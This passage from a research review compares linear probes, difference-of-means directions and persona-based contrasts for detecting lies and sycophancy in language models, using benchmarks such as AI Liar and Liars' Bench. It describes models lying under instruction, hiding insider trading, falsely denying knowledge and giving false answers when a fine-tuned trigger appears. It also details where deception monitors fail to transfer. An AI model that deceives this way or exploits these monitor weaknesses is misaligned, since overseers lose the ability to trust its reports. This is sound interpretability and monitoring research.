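| High stakes | 1,500 user messages per class, written by GPT-4o | 20 | Anthropic-HH (2,984 conversations) |
| Sycophancy | 1,368 replies per class to a professor's claim about a city, translation, company or general fact | 19 | The same format with arithmetic (1,000) |

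The test sets differ in how closely they resemble the training data. AI Liar pairs, like those in the deception training set, keep the reply the same and change only the system prompt. For example, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt isn't made of cotton, which is honest under one prompt and a lie under the other. The deceptive prompt also promises a reward for selling the shirt, so a detector could score well by picking up on the motive rather than the lie. In Roleplaying, the replies differ instead, as when a student who has put off an assignment either admits it or invents a grandmother's operation.

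Anthropic-HH contains real multi-turn conversations, which are quite unlike the single messages in the high-stakes training data. The arithmetic set is the closest to its training data, since only the subject of the professor's claim is new.

| Method | Pooling | AI Liar | Roleplaying | Both deception sets | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
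| Difference of means | Average | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression | Last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression | Average | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression | Attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression on averaged tokens scores highest on deception overall and on high stakes, while the last-token difference of means scores highest on sycophancy. The overall deception score mostly reflects Roleplaying, which supplies 742 of the 796 examples. On AI Liar, the difference of means scores highest, at 0.992, but three other detectors are within about 0.03 of it, and 54 examples are too few to rank them reliably.

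Most of these leads are small compared with the sampling error. For the best version of each method, the 95% intervals on deception are 0.69–0.76 for logistic regression and 0.66–0.73 for the difference of means. On sycophancy they are 0.84–0.88 and 0.86–0.90. The intervals overlap on both of these tasks but not on high stakes, where they are 0.76–0.79 and 0.72–0.75. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, since all the detectors score the same examples. A more sensitive test would resample the examples many times and compute the difference between two detectors each time.

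Comparing the best version of each method also mixes the effect of the method with that of pooling. With last-token pooling, the difference of means is ahead on all four test sets, by 0.141 on AI Liar, 0.115 on Roleplaying, 0.032 on sycophancy and 0.001 on high stakes. With averaging, logistic regression is ahead by 0.052 on Roleplaying, 0.037 on high stakes and 0.023 on sycophancy, but behind by 0.018 on AI Liar. Changing the pooling rule therefore reverses the ranking on Roleplaying and sycophancy.

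For last-token deception detectors, scores on held-out examples from the training data did not predict which method would transfer better. Logistic regression scored 0.996 on those examples and the difference of means scored 0.948, but the difference of means transferred much better.

The results change again when false positives are limited to 1%. At that limit, the last-token difference of means caught 20.0% of the sycophantic replies about arithmetic, and no other detector caught more than 5.2%. On Roleplaying, averaged logistic regression caught the most, at 7.8%. The arithmetic set has 500 candid replies, so the limit allows only five false alarms, and a few unusual replies could shift these rates considerably.

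### Why pooling can reverse the ranking

In the sycophancy data, a candid reply might be "I think 18 - 12 = 6" and a sycophantic one "I think 18 - 12 = 5". The reply has 11 tokens that count, and both versions are the same up to the answer.

A hypothetical example shows how much averaging can reduce the separation between classes. Suppose the two classes differ by 2 at the last of 11 tokens and not at all elsewhere, and each token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging divides the gap by 11 but the noise by only √11, so the separation falls from 2 to 0.60. If the classes instead differ by 0.6 at every token, averaging raises the separation from 0.6 to 1.99.

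| Where the classes differ | AUROC, last token | AUROC, average |
|---|---|---|
| By 2 at the last of 11 tokens | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| By 0.6 at each of 11 tokens | 0.66 | 0.92 |

The first row resembles the sycophancy replies, and the second resembles the high-stakes conversations. The attention probe can adapt to either. In one sycophantic example, it placed 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeats the user's answer.

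This explains why averaging hurts sycophancy detectors, but not why it hurts the difference of means more than logistic regression, which changes which method is better. On held-out examples, averaging lowers the difference of means' score from 0.976 to 0.928, but logistic regression's only from 0.975 to 0.970. On arithmetic, the difference of means loses 0.077 and logistic regression loses 0.022. The likely reason is that averaging mixes in variation from the rest of the reply, such as the city or the numbers that the claim is about, and only the trained probe can learn to subtract some of it. A researcher who knows which token carries the evidence can read that token alone and has less need for the trained probe's correction.

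The opposite happened on deception, where last-token pooling hurt logistic regression far more than it hurt the difference of means. One possible cause is that Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words from every training statement, so the last token falls mid-sentence in the training data but at the end of a finished answer in the test sets. Activations may vary in different directions at those two points, which would harm the trained probe more, as in the two-dimensional illustration. Comparing probes trained on truncated replies with probes trained on complete ones would test this explanation.

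### Sycophancy or agreement

Bajwa and Poesio say they did not check whether their sycophancy detectors respond to mere agreement. However, 29% of the negative examples in their data are honest agreement, where the professor is right and the model says so.

Only 29% of the candid replies agree with the user, which is too few for this test to reveal that a detector is picking up agreement rather than sycophancy. A detector of agreement would give the same high score to every sycophantic reply and to that 29% of candid ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The scores on arithmetic run from 0.802 to 0.879, so if the arithmetic set has about the same share of honest agreement, a detector that didn't measure whether the claim was true would rank third of six.

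All five detectors score above 0.92 on held-out examples from the training subjects. Agreement alone can't explain scores that high, so the detectors must have learned something about whether the claim was right, at least for cities, translations, companies and general facts. It is unclear how much of this carries over to arithmetic. Scoring sycophantic replies against honest agreements only, with the disagreements left out, would show how much does.

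### Steering the same directions

Bajwa and Poesio also steered the model by adding three of the directions to its activations: the averaged difference of means, the averaged logistic regression and the attention probe's direction. They scaled each direction so that a steering strength of 1 covers the gap between the class averages, and applied it at five neighbouring layers. To test the model's own judgement, they showed it a transcript without the behaviour, steered only the transcript's tokens, and asked whether the behaviour was present. They recorded how far the probability of "yes" over "no" moved, on a scale where 1 is the full difference between transcripts without and with the behaviour. To test its replies, they steered the model as it wrote 24 answers per setting, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 10.

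The difference of means had the largest effect on the model's judgement for two of the three behaviours. At a push of 2, it moved the judgement by 1.34 on Anthropic-HH, compared with 0.68 for the attention direction and 0.32 for averaged logistic regression. On Roleplaying, the figures were 0.35, 0.21 and 0.04. On AI Liar, no method moved the judgement by more than 0.09. For sycophancy about arithmetic, the attention direction had the largest effect, at 0.77, compared with 0.40 for the difference of means.

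The replies mostly stayed the same. On Anthropic-HH, a push of 2 along the difference-of-means direction raised the rating for treating a situation as high-stakes only from 1.67 to 2.38, although it had shifted the model's judgement by more than the full difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. On high-stakes messages of the kind used in training, the same push raised the rating from 4.08 to 7.54.

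For sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions. A push of 1 along the difference of means raised the sycophancy rating of the arithmetic replies from 1.04 to 9.42, but moved the model's judgement by 0.92 in the wrong direction, towards "not sycophantic". Coherence also fell from 8.17 to 4.17, so part of the increase in the rating may come from damaged text, and nobody checked the ratings against human ones. The best sycophancy detector, the last-token difference of means, was not among the directions used for steering, so the reversal may come from averaging, which dilutes the steering direction as it does the detector.

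### The chosen layer and the size of the model

Bajwa and Poesio tested all five detectors at the layer they had picked using the averaged difference of means, which favours that detector. This advantage can't explain averaged logistic regression's wins, which might have been larger at another layer.

For deception, the training scores also gave little basis for choosing a layer. The difference of means scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000, so the earlier one was used. Near-ties on training data don't show which layer transfers best, and the tests of lie detectors below show that changing the layer can change a transfer score by far more than 0.05.

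A difference of means may also do worse in an 8-billion-parameter model, since Marks and Tegmark found it weakest in their smallest model. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that model size also explains why their scores are lower than earlier ones. On Anthropic-HH, McKenzie and colleagues reported about 0.96 for an attention probe on a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.755 in Bajwa and Poesio's tests. But size seems to account for only a small part of that gap, because when McKenzie and colleagues applied one kind of probe to models of 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, it scored 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916.

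Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared trained probes with difference-of-means directions on Llama-3.3-70B. According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive replies from transcripts unrelated to deception, while the methods were fairly similar at distinguishing deceptive replies from honest ones. Most transcripts a monitor scores are unrelated to deception, so logistic regression's advantage could matter in practice.

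### How Liars' Bench was built

Two deception test sets can't show whether a method's advantage holds for lies in general. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is broader, with 72,863 on-policy lies and honest replies from four models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. A reply counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false. The model's belief is defined as what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

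| Dataset | Situation | What counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The user asks whether a simple statement is true, and the system prompt asks for the truth or for deception | A wrong answer about a statement the model otherwise gets right |
| Convincing game | The system prompt tells the model to lie about itself or to persuade the user that it has some trait | Claiming the opposite of its usual self-description |
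| Harm-pressure choice | The user announces a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject | Choosing a different letter than without the harmful purpose |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The same questions, but the user asks only whether the model knows the answer | Denying knowledge that the model has shown elsewhere |
| Insider trading | The model has traded on inside information | Concealing this |
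| Gender secret | Fine-tuning has taught the model to keep the user's gender secret | Denying that it knows |
| Soft trigger | Fine-tuning has taught the model to answer falsely when a trigger appears | The false answer |

According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), Kretschmar and colleagues established what the model believed. For instructed deception, they kept a statement only if the model answered correctly under at least four neutral prompts. If the model then ignored an instruction to deceive and answered correctly, they labelled the reply honest. Labelling by the instruction alone, as in Kumar's training data, would have wrongly marked that reply as deceptive.

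Not every model appears in every dataset. Gemma produced fewer than 100 lies under harm pressure, so Kretschmar and colleagues left it out of both harm-pressure sets. They left Mistral and Qwen out of the convincing game because the models' descriptions of themselves were too inconsistent to establish a belief. Class sizes are also uneven. For example, Llama's knowledge-report set has 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers.

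### What the benchmark's own detectors achieved

The benchmark's basic linear detector, the Mean Probe, is trained on statements made under honest and deceptive instructions and averages over the reply. Its average AUROC is 0.682 on Llama, 0.570 on Mistral, 0.530 on Qwen and 0.527 on Gemma. A language model that reads the transcript did best overall, but it could not detect the lies in the knowledge reports, because "I don't know" looks the same whether or not it is true.

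The Mean Probe performs poorly partly because of the layer it reads, which on Llama is layer 20 of 80. *The Geometry of Lies* trained a probe by the same recipe at layer 40, and the average score rose from 0.682 to 0.778. On the knowledge reports, the score rose from 0.109, which means the probe ranked nearly everything backwards, to 0.936. The method, training data and test data were the same at both layers, so the layer alone explains the difference. Even at layer 40, the probe caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

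Changing the test data had an equally large effect. The layer-40 probe scored 0.971 on a separate collection of Llama's lies but below 0.5 on insider trading. The same researchers also trained logistic regressions on one dataset at a time. These averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 transfer scores were below chance. Training on five datasets together and testing on the sixth raised the transfer average to 0.850.

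More flexible detectors also transfer poorly from instructed deception to other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks on instructed deception, using text, word probabilities and activations from up to six layers. With the most data and access, the networks averaged 0.99 on instructed deception and 0.67 on other kinds of lie. On harm-pressure choice, they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Making the networks 25 times larger raised transfer scores by an average of 0.03. Adding training examples beyond about 560 kept improving scores on instructed deception but slightly lowered scores on other lies, probably because the networks fitted instructed deception increasingly closely.

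### Two methods on four kinds of lie

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (July 2026) tests logistic regression and a difference of means on four of these datasets. The main comparison uses activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% of its depth, as in the original benchmark, and at 66%, where earlier work had found deception easiest to detect. The training data for this comparison combine the benchmark's labelled examples with 1,000 fabrications from DolusChat, a separate collection that also contains omissions and exaggerations. The detectors train on individual tokens and score the average activation of each reply.

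The comparison also includes three more structured detectors. The first reduces each activation to two dimensions, meant to represent truth and whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The second repeatedly fits a direction and removes it. The third is a quadratic classifier, which is not linear because it can use products of pairs of coordinates. Another probe is trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half to show how separable the data are when the labels are available.

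| Dataset (AUROC) | Depth | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Two-dimensional projection | Repeated removal | Quadratic classifier | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 20% | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| | 66% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 20% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| | 66% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
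| Harm-pressure choice | 20% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| | 66% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Knowledge report | 20% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| | 66% | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Averaged over the eight results, logistic regression scores 0.47 and the difference of means 0.41. The gap comes entirely from the convincing game. On the other three datasets, both methods average about 0.36, and their scores never differ by more than 0.06. Sampling error alone is about ±0.05 on Mistral's harm-pressure choice set, which has 195 lies and 697 honest answers. The study includes no significance tests.

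The one large difference is hard to interpret because the replies in this comparison probably came from a model other than Mistral. According to Goyal and colleagues, the released benchmark has no convincing-game replies by Mistral. If so, Mistral was processing lies about another model's personality, and the result shows which method better recognises replies written under an instruction to lie, rather than which better detects Mistral contradicting its own beliefs.

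A second comparison, on Gemma 2 27B at about 67% depth, has the same pattern. Logistic regression leads by 0.67 to 0.53 on the convincing game and by 0.51 to 0.44 on the gender secret. The methods tie at 0.48 on harm-pressure choice, and the difference of means is slightly ahead on the knowledge reports, at 0.37 to 0.35. When sparse autoencoder features replace the raw activations, the difference of means rises to 0.63 on the convincing game while logistic regression stays at 0.67, so most of the gap on that task depends on how the activations are represented. Gemma 2 is not one of the benchmark's four models either, and nobody had established what it believes, so a statement counted as a lie may be one it believes is true.

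The shares of lies that the detectors flag exaggerate the differences between them, because both methods used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which has no special meaning for a difference of means. On harm-pressure choice at 20% depth, logistic regression caught 96% of lies and the difference of means caught none, although their AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.62.

Results also depended on the kind of lie in the training data. With logistic regression at 20% depth, training on exaggerations worked best for the convincing game, fabrications for harm-pressure choice and omissions for the knowledge reports, while the gender secret did best without any DolusChat examples. At 66% depth, fabrications worked best for the convincing game and omissions for harm-pressure choice. The full mixture was never best. Broader data helped in the Llama experiments described above, however, and *The Geometry of Lies* cites a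 finding by Ying and colleagues that a probe trained on pooled settings did about as well as the best single-setting probe. Mixing three kinds of lie from the same collection may add less variety than mixing five separately built datasets.

### Results far below chance

*Beyond Liars' Bench* interprets the scores near 0.14 on the knowledge reports as evidence that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. The Llama results make this interpretation doubtful, because changing the layer raised the score from 0.109 to 0.936.

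The wording of the replies offers a simpler explanation. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in the knowledge reports are denials, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Flagging every denial as a lie, without looking at any activations, would give an AUROC of 0.916. Treating denials as more honest than claims of knowledge would give 0.084. Almost any direction will score "I don't know" and "Yes" differently, and on this dataset that difference produces a very high or very low AUROC.

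*The Geometry of Lies* reports that the central 95% of random directions at Llama's middle layer score as high as 0.926 on the knowledge reports. A random direction is equally likely to point either way, so the range also extends down to roughly 0.07. A score of 0.12 or 0.14 on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of a systematic effect.

On Mistral, a tendency to score denials below claims of knowledge can't fully explain the detector's AUROC of 0.14 on the full set. All 697 of the model's lies are denials, but so are 1,073 of its 1,661 honest answers. A detector that ranked every denial below every claim of knowledge, and treated all denials alike, would score 0.32. To score 0.14, it must also rank false denials below true ones, with an AUROC of at most 0.22 among the denials. The false and true denials answer different questions and don't all use the same words, so the topic or the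 phrasing could be responsible for that ranking.

The best way to control for wording is to compare only identical replies. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest answers consist of exactly "I do not know the answer." The layer-40 probe scored 0.779 on these, somewhat above 0.733, the top of the random range. It therefore seems to detect more than wording, though the questions still differ. Persona contrasts have the same problem on this dataset.

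### How much each choice changes the score

The table shows how much AUROC changes in the two head-to-head comparisons when one choice varies and the others stay fixed. It gives the smallest and largest changes, calculated from the transfer results above for logistic regression and the difference of means. In the pooling and test-set rows, "Llama" means the 8-billion-parameter model.

| What changes | Model | Change in AUROC |
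|---|---|---|
| Method, with averaged tokens | Llama | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Method, with the last token | Llama | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Last token or average | Llama | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| AI Liar or Roleplaying | Llama | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| Method, outside the convincing game | Mistral | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| Method, in the convincing game | Mistral | 0.14 and 0.40 |
| 20% or 66% depth | Mistral | 0.01 to 0.33 |
| Best or worst of four datasets | Mistral | 0.31 to 0.71 |

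The choice of method changes the outcome in a few cases. Logistic regression is clearly better on the convincing game, and its advantage grows with depth, from 0.14 to 0.40. It is also better on high-stakes conversations when both methods average over tokens. Difference of means is clearly better on Roleplaying when both methods use only the last token, although logistic regression averaged over tokens beats both last-token detectors.

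The two methods perform almost identically on the harm-pressure datasets. Both fall from above 0.6 to 0.31 on harm-pressure choice when the layer changes, and both rank the knowledge reports backwards at both layers. On the gender secret, both stay between 0.40 and 0.56, while a linear probe trained on that dataset separates it perfectly. Mistral's activations therefore contain a direction that separates the gender-secret data, but neither method finds it from examples of other lies.

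## Directions built from role-played personas

Probes trained on one kind of lie from Liars' Bench mostly failed to detect the others. Instead of labelling lies, a researcher can build a difference-of-means direction by asking the model to play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations for each.

### From opposed roles to a direction

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* builds its deception direction in five steps.

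1. Write two opposed groups of roles. The eight deceptive roles include a spin doctor, who stresses favourable facts and leaves damaging ones unspoken, and a gatekeeper, who decides what information gets through. The seven honest ones include an archivist, a fact-checker and a whistleblower.
2. Put the same questions to every role. There are ten, all about omission, such as what to tell whoever takes over a project when past decisions reflect badly on you. With two versions of each role's instructions, that makes 20 replies per role.
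3. Average the activations over the tokens of each reply, leaving out the instructions and the question.
4. Average over a role's replies to get one vector $v_p$ for the role.
5. Average the role vectors in each group and subtract:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} v_p - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} v_p$$

Here $D$ is the group of deceptive roles and $H$ the group of honest ones. A new reply's score is the projection of its average activation onto $d$.

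Every role counts equally, so the number of roles limits the precision of the direction. Suppose each role has a style that shifts its vector by a random amount with standard deviation $s$. With eight roles in one group and seven in the other, the error in the direction $d$ is $s\sqrt{1/8+1/7} = 0.52s$, and asking each role more questions won't reduce it. With 12 roles and 13, the error falls to $0.40s$. A style that a whole group shares doesn't average out, so if the deceptive characters all write guardedly, guardedness becomes part of the direction.

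The roles may also differ in how much they resemble the model's default assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and applied principal component analysis to the role vectors. In all three models, the main component ran from theatrical characters such as bards and ghosts to assistant-like ones such as reviewers and consultants. When Mahadik and Skapars placed the default assistant among their roles, it lay near the honest group. Their direction may therefore partly measure distance from the default assistant, and a monitor built on it could flag an honest reply given in an unusual character.

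### Persona vectors as monitors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and steer traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They built each vector by contrasting instructions to show a trait with instructions to show its opposite, rather than by contrasting two groups of characters. According to Lu and colleagues, their main finding was that linear directions can govern character traits, and that later training can push a model along them in unexpected ways. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues' procedure for seven traits, with five versions of each instruction and 20 questions. It keeps a reply only if a second model scores it at least 50 out of 100 for both showing the trait and coherence. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extends the approach to 53 traits.

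*Neural Transparency* (2025) tested how closely the projections follow the strength of a trait. Claude Haiku wrote system prompts that specified different levels of each trait. In a regression, those levels explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement and 34% for hallucination. Because the prompts specified the traits, the test doesn't show whether the scores would reveal sycophancy that nobody had asked for.

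Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector from the default assistant's vector and tracked the projection onto the resulting direction through conversations. In one conversation between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in distress, the projection drifted away from the assistant end, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, though nobody had told it to change character. The projection measures distance from the default persona rather than any particular behaviour, so it gives only a general warning.

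### Ten datasets of deception and sycophancy

In May 2026, Mahadik and Skapars tested their directions on Llama 3.2-3B with five deception datasets (AI Liar, Roleplaying and three parts of Liars' Bench) and five sycophancy datasets. Three of the sycophancy datasets come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark of social sycophancy, and cover validating the user, being indirect and accepting the user's framing. For sycophancy, they contrasted five roles such as a flatterer and a yes-man with five such as a critic and a tough-love mentor.

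The simpler of the two ways to use the roles requires no training. It scores each reply by its projection onto the contrast $d$ or onto the first principal component of the role vectors. Both directions transferred to the new datasets more consistently than the later components did.

The other way is to train a supervised probe in persona coordinates. This method projects each activation onto the top three principal components of the role vectors, then uses logistic regression on one dataset's labels to learn how to weight the three projections. The roles only restrict the information the probe can use, much as Yoo and Skapars restricted it by selecting components of the training data.

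For most pairs of training and test datasets, a probe trained on persona coordinates transferred better than one trained on the full activations. The gains were largest where the full-activation probe transferred poorly, and transfer got worse for a few pairs where it had already worked well. The persona probe also lost some accuracy on new examples from its own training dataset, which is expected because three coordinates discard most of the information in an activation. In Lu and colleagues' larger models, all the persona components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chats.

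The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. Probes transferred very well within a cluster but poorly between clusters, and persona coordinates mainly improved transfer between clusters. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters come from the way they built the persona axis. That can't be the whole explanation, because the clusters also appear when probes use the full activations instead of the axis. The datasets' formats or definitions of sycophancy could still be responsible.

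The sycophancy test sets contain only 22 to 40 examples each. With 11 positives and 11 negatives, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.19, so the pattern over many pairs is better evidence than any single gain. A replication on Llama 3-8B gave broadly similar results, but the main text and an appendix are inconsistent about whether that model's role vectors came from its own replies or from the smaller model's.

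### Larger models and ten more roles

*The Geometry of Lies* rebuilt the deception contrast on Llama-3.3-70B, with five versions of each role's instructions and 30 questions. At layer 20, the resulting direction scored 0.148 on the knowledge reports from Liars' Bench. The eight original deceptive roles all lie by controlling what they disclose, while nearly every lie in the knowledge reports is a denial of knowledge. The researchers therefore added four roles that falsely deny knowing something, such as a feigned novice and an amnesiac witness. They also added six honest roles, three that really don't know and three that know and say so. The extended contrast sets all 12 deceptive roles against all 13 honest ones.

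The table compares how well each detector transfers at the middle layer of each of four models. For a trained probe, transfer is its average AUROC on datasets other than the one it was trained on.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on full activations | 0.732 | 0.716 | 0.746 | 0.559 |
| Original contrast | 0.832 | 0.633 | 0.700 | 0.451 |
| Probe on three components, original roles | 0.639 | 0.760 | 0.863 | 0.476 |
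| Extended contrast | 0.916 | 0.810 | 0.921 | 0.453 |
| Probe on three components, extended roles | 0.866 | 0.704 | 0.874 | 0.539 |

The extended contrast beats the probe on full activations by 0.184 on Llama, 0.094 on Mistral and 0.175 on Gemma, and the 95% intervals exclude zero for all three. It does worse than the probe by 0.106 on Qwen. Persona coordinates help less consistently. With the original roles, they improved results on Mistral and Gemma but worsened them on Llama and Qwen.

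Some of the differences arise because the researchers fitted a one-dimensional probe to each contrast, which let the training dataset set the direction's sign. On Mistral, the original contrast scored 0.456 on harm-pressure choice, so a probe trained on that dataset reversed the direction, and its score on instructed deception fell from 0.934 to 0.066. With the sign fixed, the original contrast averages 0.775 rather than 0.633, and the extended contrast's lead over it shrinks from 0.176 to 0.034. On Qwen, fixing the sign raises the extended contrast from 0.453 to 0.517, which is still below the trained probe.

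One suspected cause of the failure on Qwen was that the model fully played its role in only 28% of replies. Moving the role into the user's message and telling the model to stay in character raised that share to 69%, but transfer rose only to 0.469. Most of the failure comes from the knowledge reports. Without them, the extended contrast scores 0.674 with the new role-play, compared with 0.608 for the trained probe. It is still unknown why the direction ranks Qwen's knowledge reports backwards.

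The layer also matters. The extended contrast beat the trained probe at all 16 depths tested on Llama, but at only 9 on Mistral, 7 on Gemma and 6 on Qwen. Gemma's 0.921 comes from block 31 of 62, and the same method scores 0.425 three blocks earlier. The researchers chose the middle layer in advance, so they didn't select it for its high score, but it may not work for a persona contrast on a new model.

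### Where the lead on Llama comes from

The probe trained on the other five datasets together, which averaged 0.850, is a stronger comparison for the extended contrast than a probe trained on only one kind of lie. With the knowledge reports left out, the five-dataset probe scored 0.915 and the extended contrast 0.917, a negligible difference. The contrast's lead over this probe therefore depends on the knowledge reports, where its score of 0.912 is unimpressive because random directions reach 0.926.

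The extended contrast's lead over the probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions also comes from a single dataset, insider trading, where the contrast scored 0.980 and the probe 0.338. At the same layer, the contrast averaged 0.899 over all five Liars' Bench datasets and the probe averaged 0.778. Without insider trading, the probe averaged 0.89 and the contrast 0.88.

Better training examples closed most of this gap without a change of method. The same kind of probe averaged 0.878 when trained on 3,285 of Llama's own answers, with labels based on the model's beliefs. That is 0.100 higher than the instruction-trained probe and 0.021 lower than the extended contrast.

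The sycophancy contrast gives another reason to doubt that the direction is specific to deception. It compares flatterers with critics and includes no deceptive roles, but it transferred at 0.936 when the knowledge reports were left out, better than the extended contrast. It scored 0.998 on the convincing game. Flattering and deceptive characters may share a lack of candour that is also present in these datasets, though no experiment has isolated it.

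To test whether the choice of roles mattered, the researchers drew 35 roles at random from Lu and colleagues' collection and repeatedly split them into groups of the same sizes. The extended contrast's transfer of 0.916 was well above the random contrasts' 97.5th percentile of 0.828, so contrasting deceptive roles with honest ones does help. But the ten new roles had raised the five-dataset average by only 0.101, and about one in six random additions raised it by as much, so the new roles' benefit may have little to do with denying knowledge.

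### Replies with identical wording

A contrast built from the ten new roles alone reached an AUROC of 0.919 on Llama's knowledge reports, but it was detecting the phrase "I don't know" rather than lying. At a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know.

*The Geometry of Lies* controls for this by comparing only replies with the same text. For Gemma, only the opening sentence is the same.

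| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies / honest replies | 78 / 112 | 494 / 729 | 435 / 128 | 34 / 85 |
| Original contrast | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.504 | 0.484 |
| Extended contrast | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.518 | 0.624 |
| Instruction-trained probe | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.481 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Top of the random range | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |

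On Llama, the extended contrast's score of 0.721 is above chance but within the range of random directions, so it is not evidence that the roles captured anything about lying. On Qwen, both contrasts score close to chance. On Mistral, however, the original contrast scores above the range of random directions. Gemma has too few lies to draw a conclusion.

A test with identical replies isn't perfectly fair either, because the questions differ. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection competition, measured how much the questions alone can reveal. In its *aletheia retrospective*, Gemma 3 27B first answered several hundred trivia questions five times each. The researchers kept 60 that it always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three other language models then judged the transcripts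 without access to Gemma's activations, with AUROCs from 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a smaller model could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

Models know many of the same things, so if one model can answer a question, another probably can too. A direction that only tracks how familiar a topic is could therefore separate false denials from true ones. The questions in the knowledge reports are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a direction can score between 0.7 and 0.8 on identical replies without detecting lying.

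### The knowledge direction

If a model lies about its knowledge by denying that it knows an answer, a detector could look for the knowledge instead of the lie. *The Geometry of Lies* builds a direction for this from 60 general questions that a 70-billion-parameter model can answer and 60 that nobody can answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. Claude Opus wrote both sets. Each question appears in the format of the knowledge reports, and the researchers write the model's reply, using one of two fixed denials. The direction is the average activation over the denials after answerable questions minus the average over the denials after unanswerable ones. Both groups contain the same replies, so the subtraction cancels the effect of their wording.

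The questions' wording doesn't cancel out when the means are subtracted, and a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. A second set of matched questions reduced this to 86%. The direction built from it had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original direction and gave nearly the same results.

On identical replies, the knowledge direction scored above the random range on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly above it on Qwen. But its lead over the instruction-trained probe on Llama was within sampling error. Its other results depended more on the format. It scored 0.865 on all of Llama's knowledge reports, but only 0.349 after the researchers removed the part of the direction that responds to the words of a denial. When they rebuilt it without the benchmark's question format, its average transfer on Mistral fell from 0.799 to 0.614, while its score on identical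 replies hardly changed.

On Gemma, the direction ranked lies below honest answers on instructed deception (0.277) and on a separate set of the model's own lies (0.236). The gender-secret fine-tunes gave opposite results on Llama and Mistral. The direction scored 0.861 on Llama, above the random range's upper limit of 0.824, but only 0.440 on Mistral.

A failure on a fine-tuned model doesn't necessarily count against the detector. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, show that models trained to lie often don't hold the belief they are supposed to deny. If that were true of Mistral's fine-tune, the detector would have no hidden knowledge to find.

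Adding the knowledge direction to the extended contrast raised transfer by 0.032 on Mistral and 0.060 on Qwen, lowered it by 0.061 on Gemma, and left it almost unchanged on Llama, at 0.922.

The Concealed Information Test is another way to look for concealed knowledge, besides comparing known with unknowable questions. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a distinctive reaction to it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts this test to language models by comparing their activations across items, without a separate reference set. It reports that the test distinguishes hidden from missing knowledge in models not trained to evade it.

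### Held-out lies, strict thresholds and a competition

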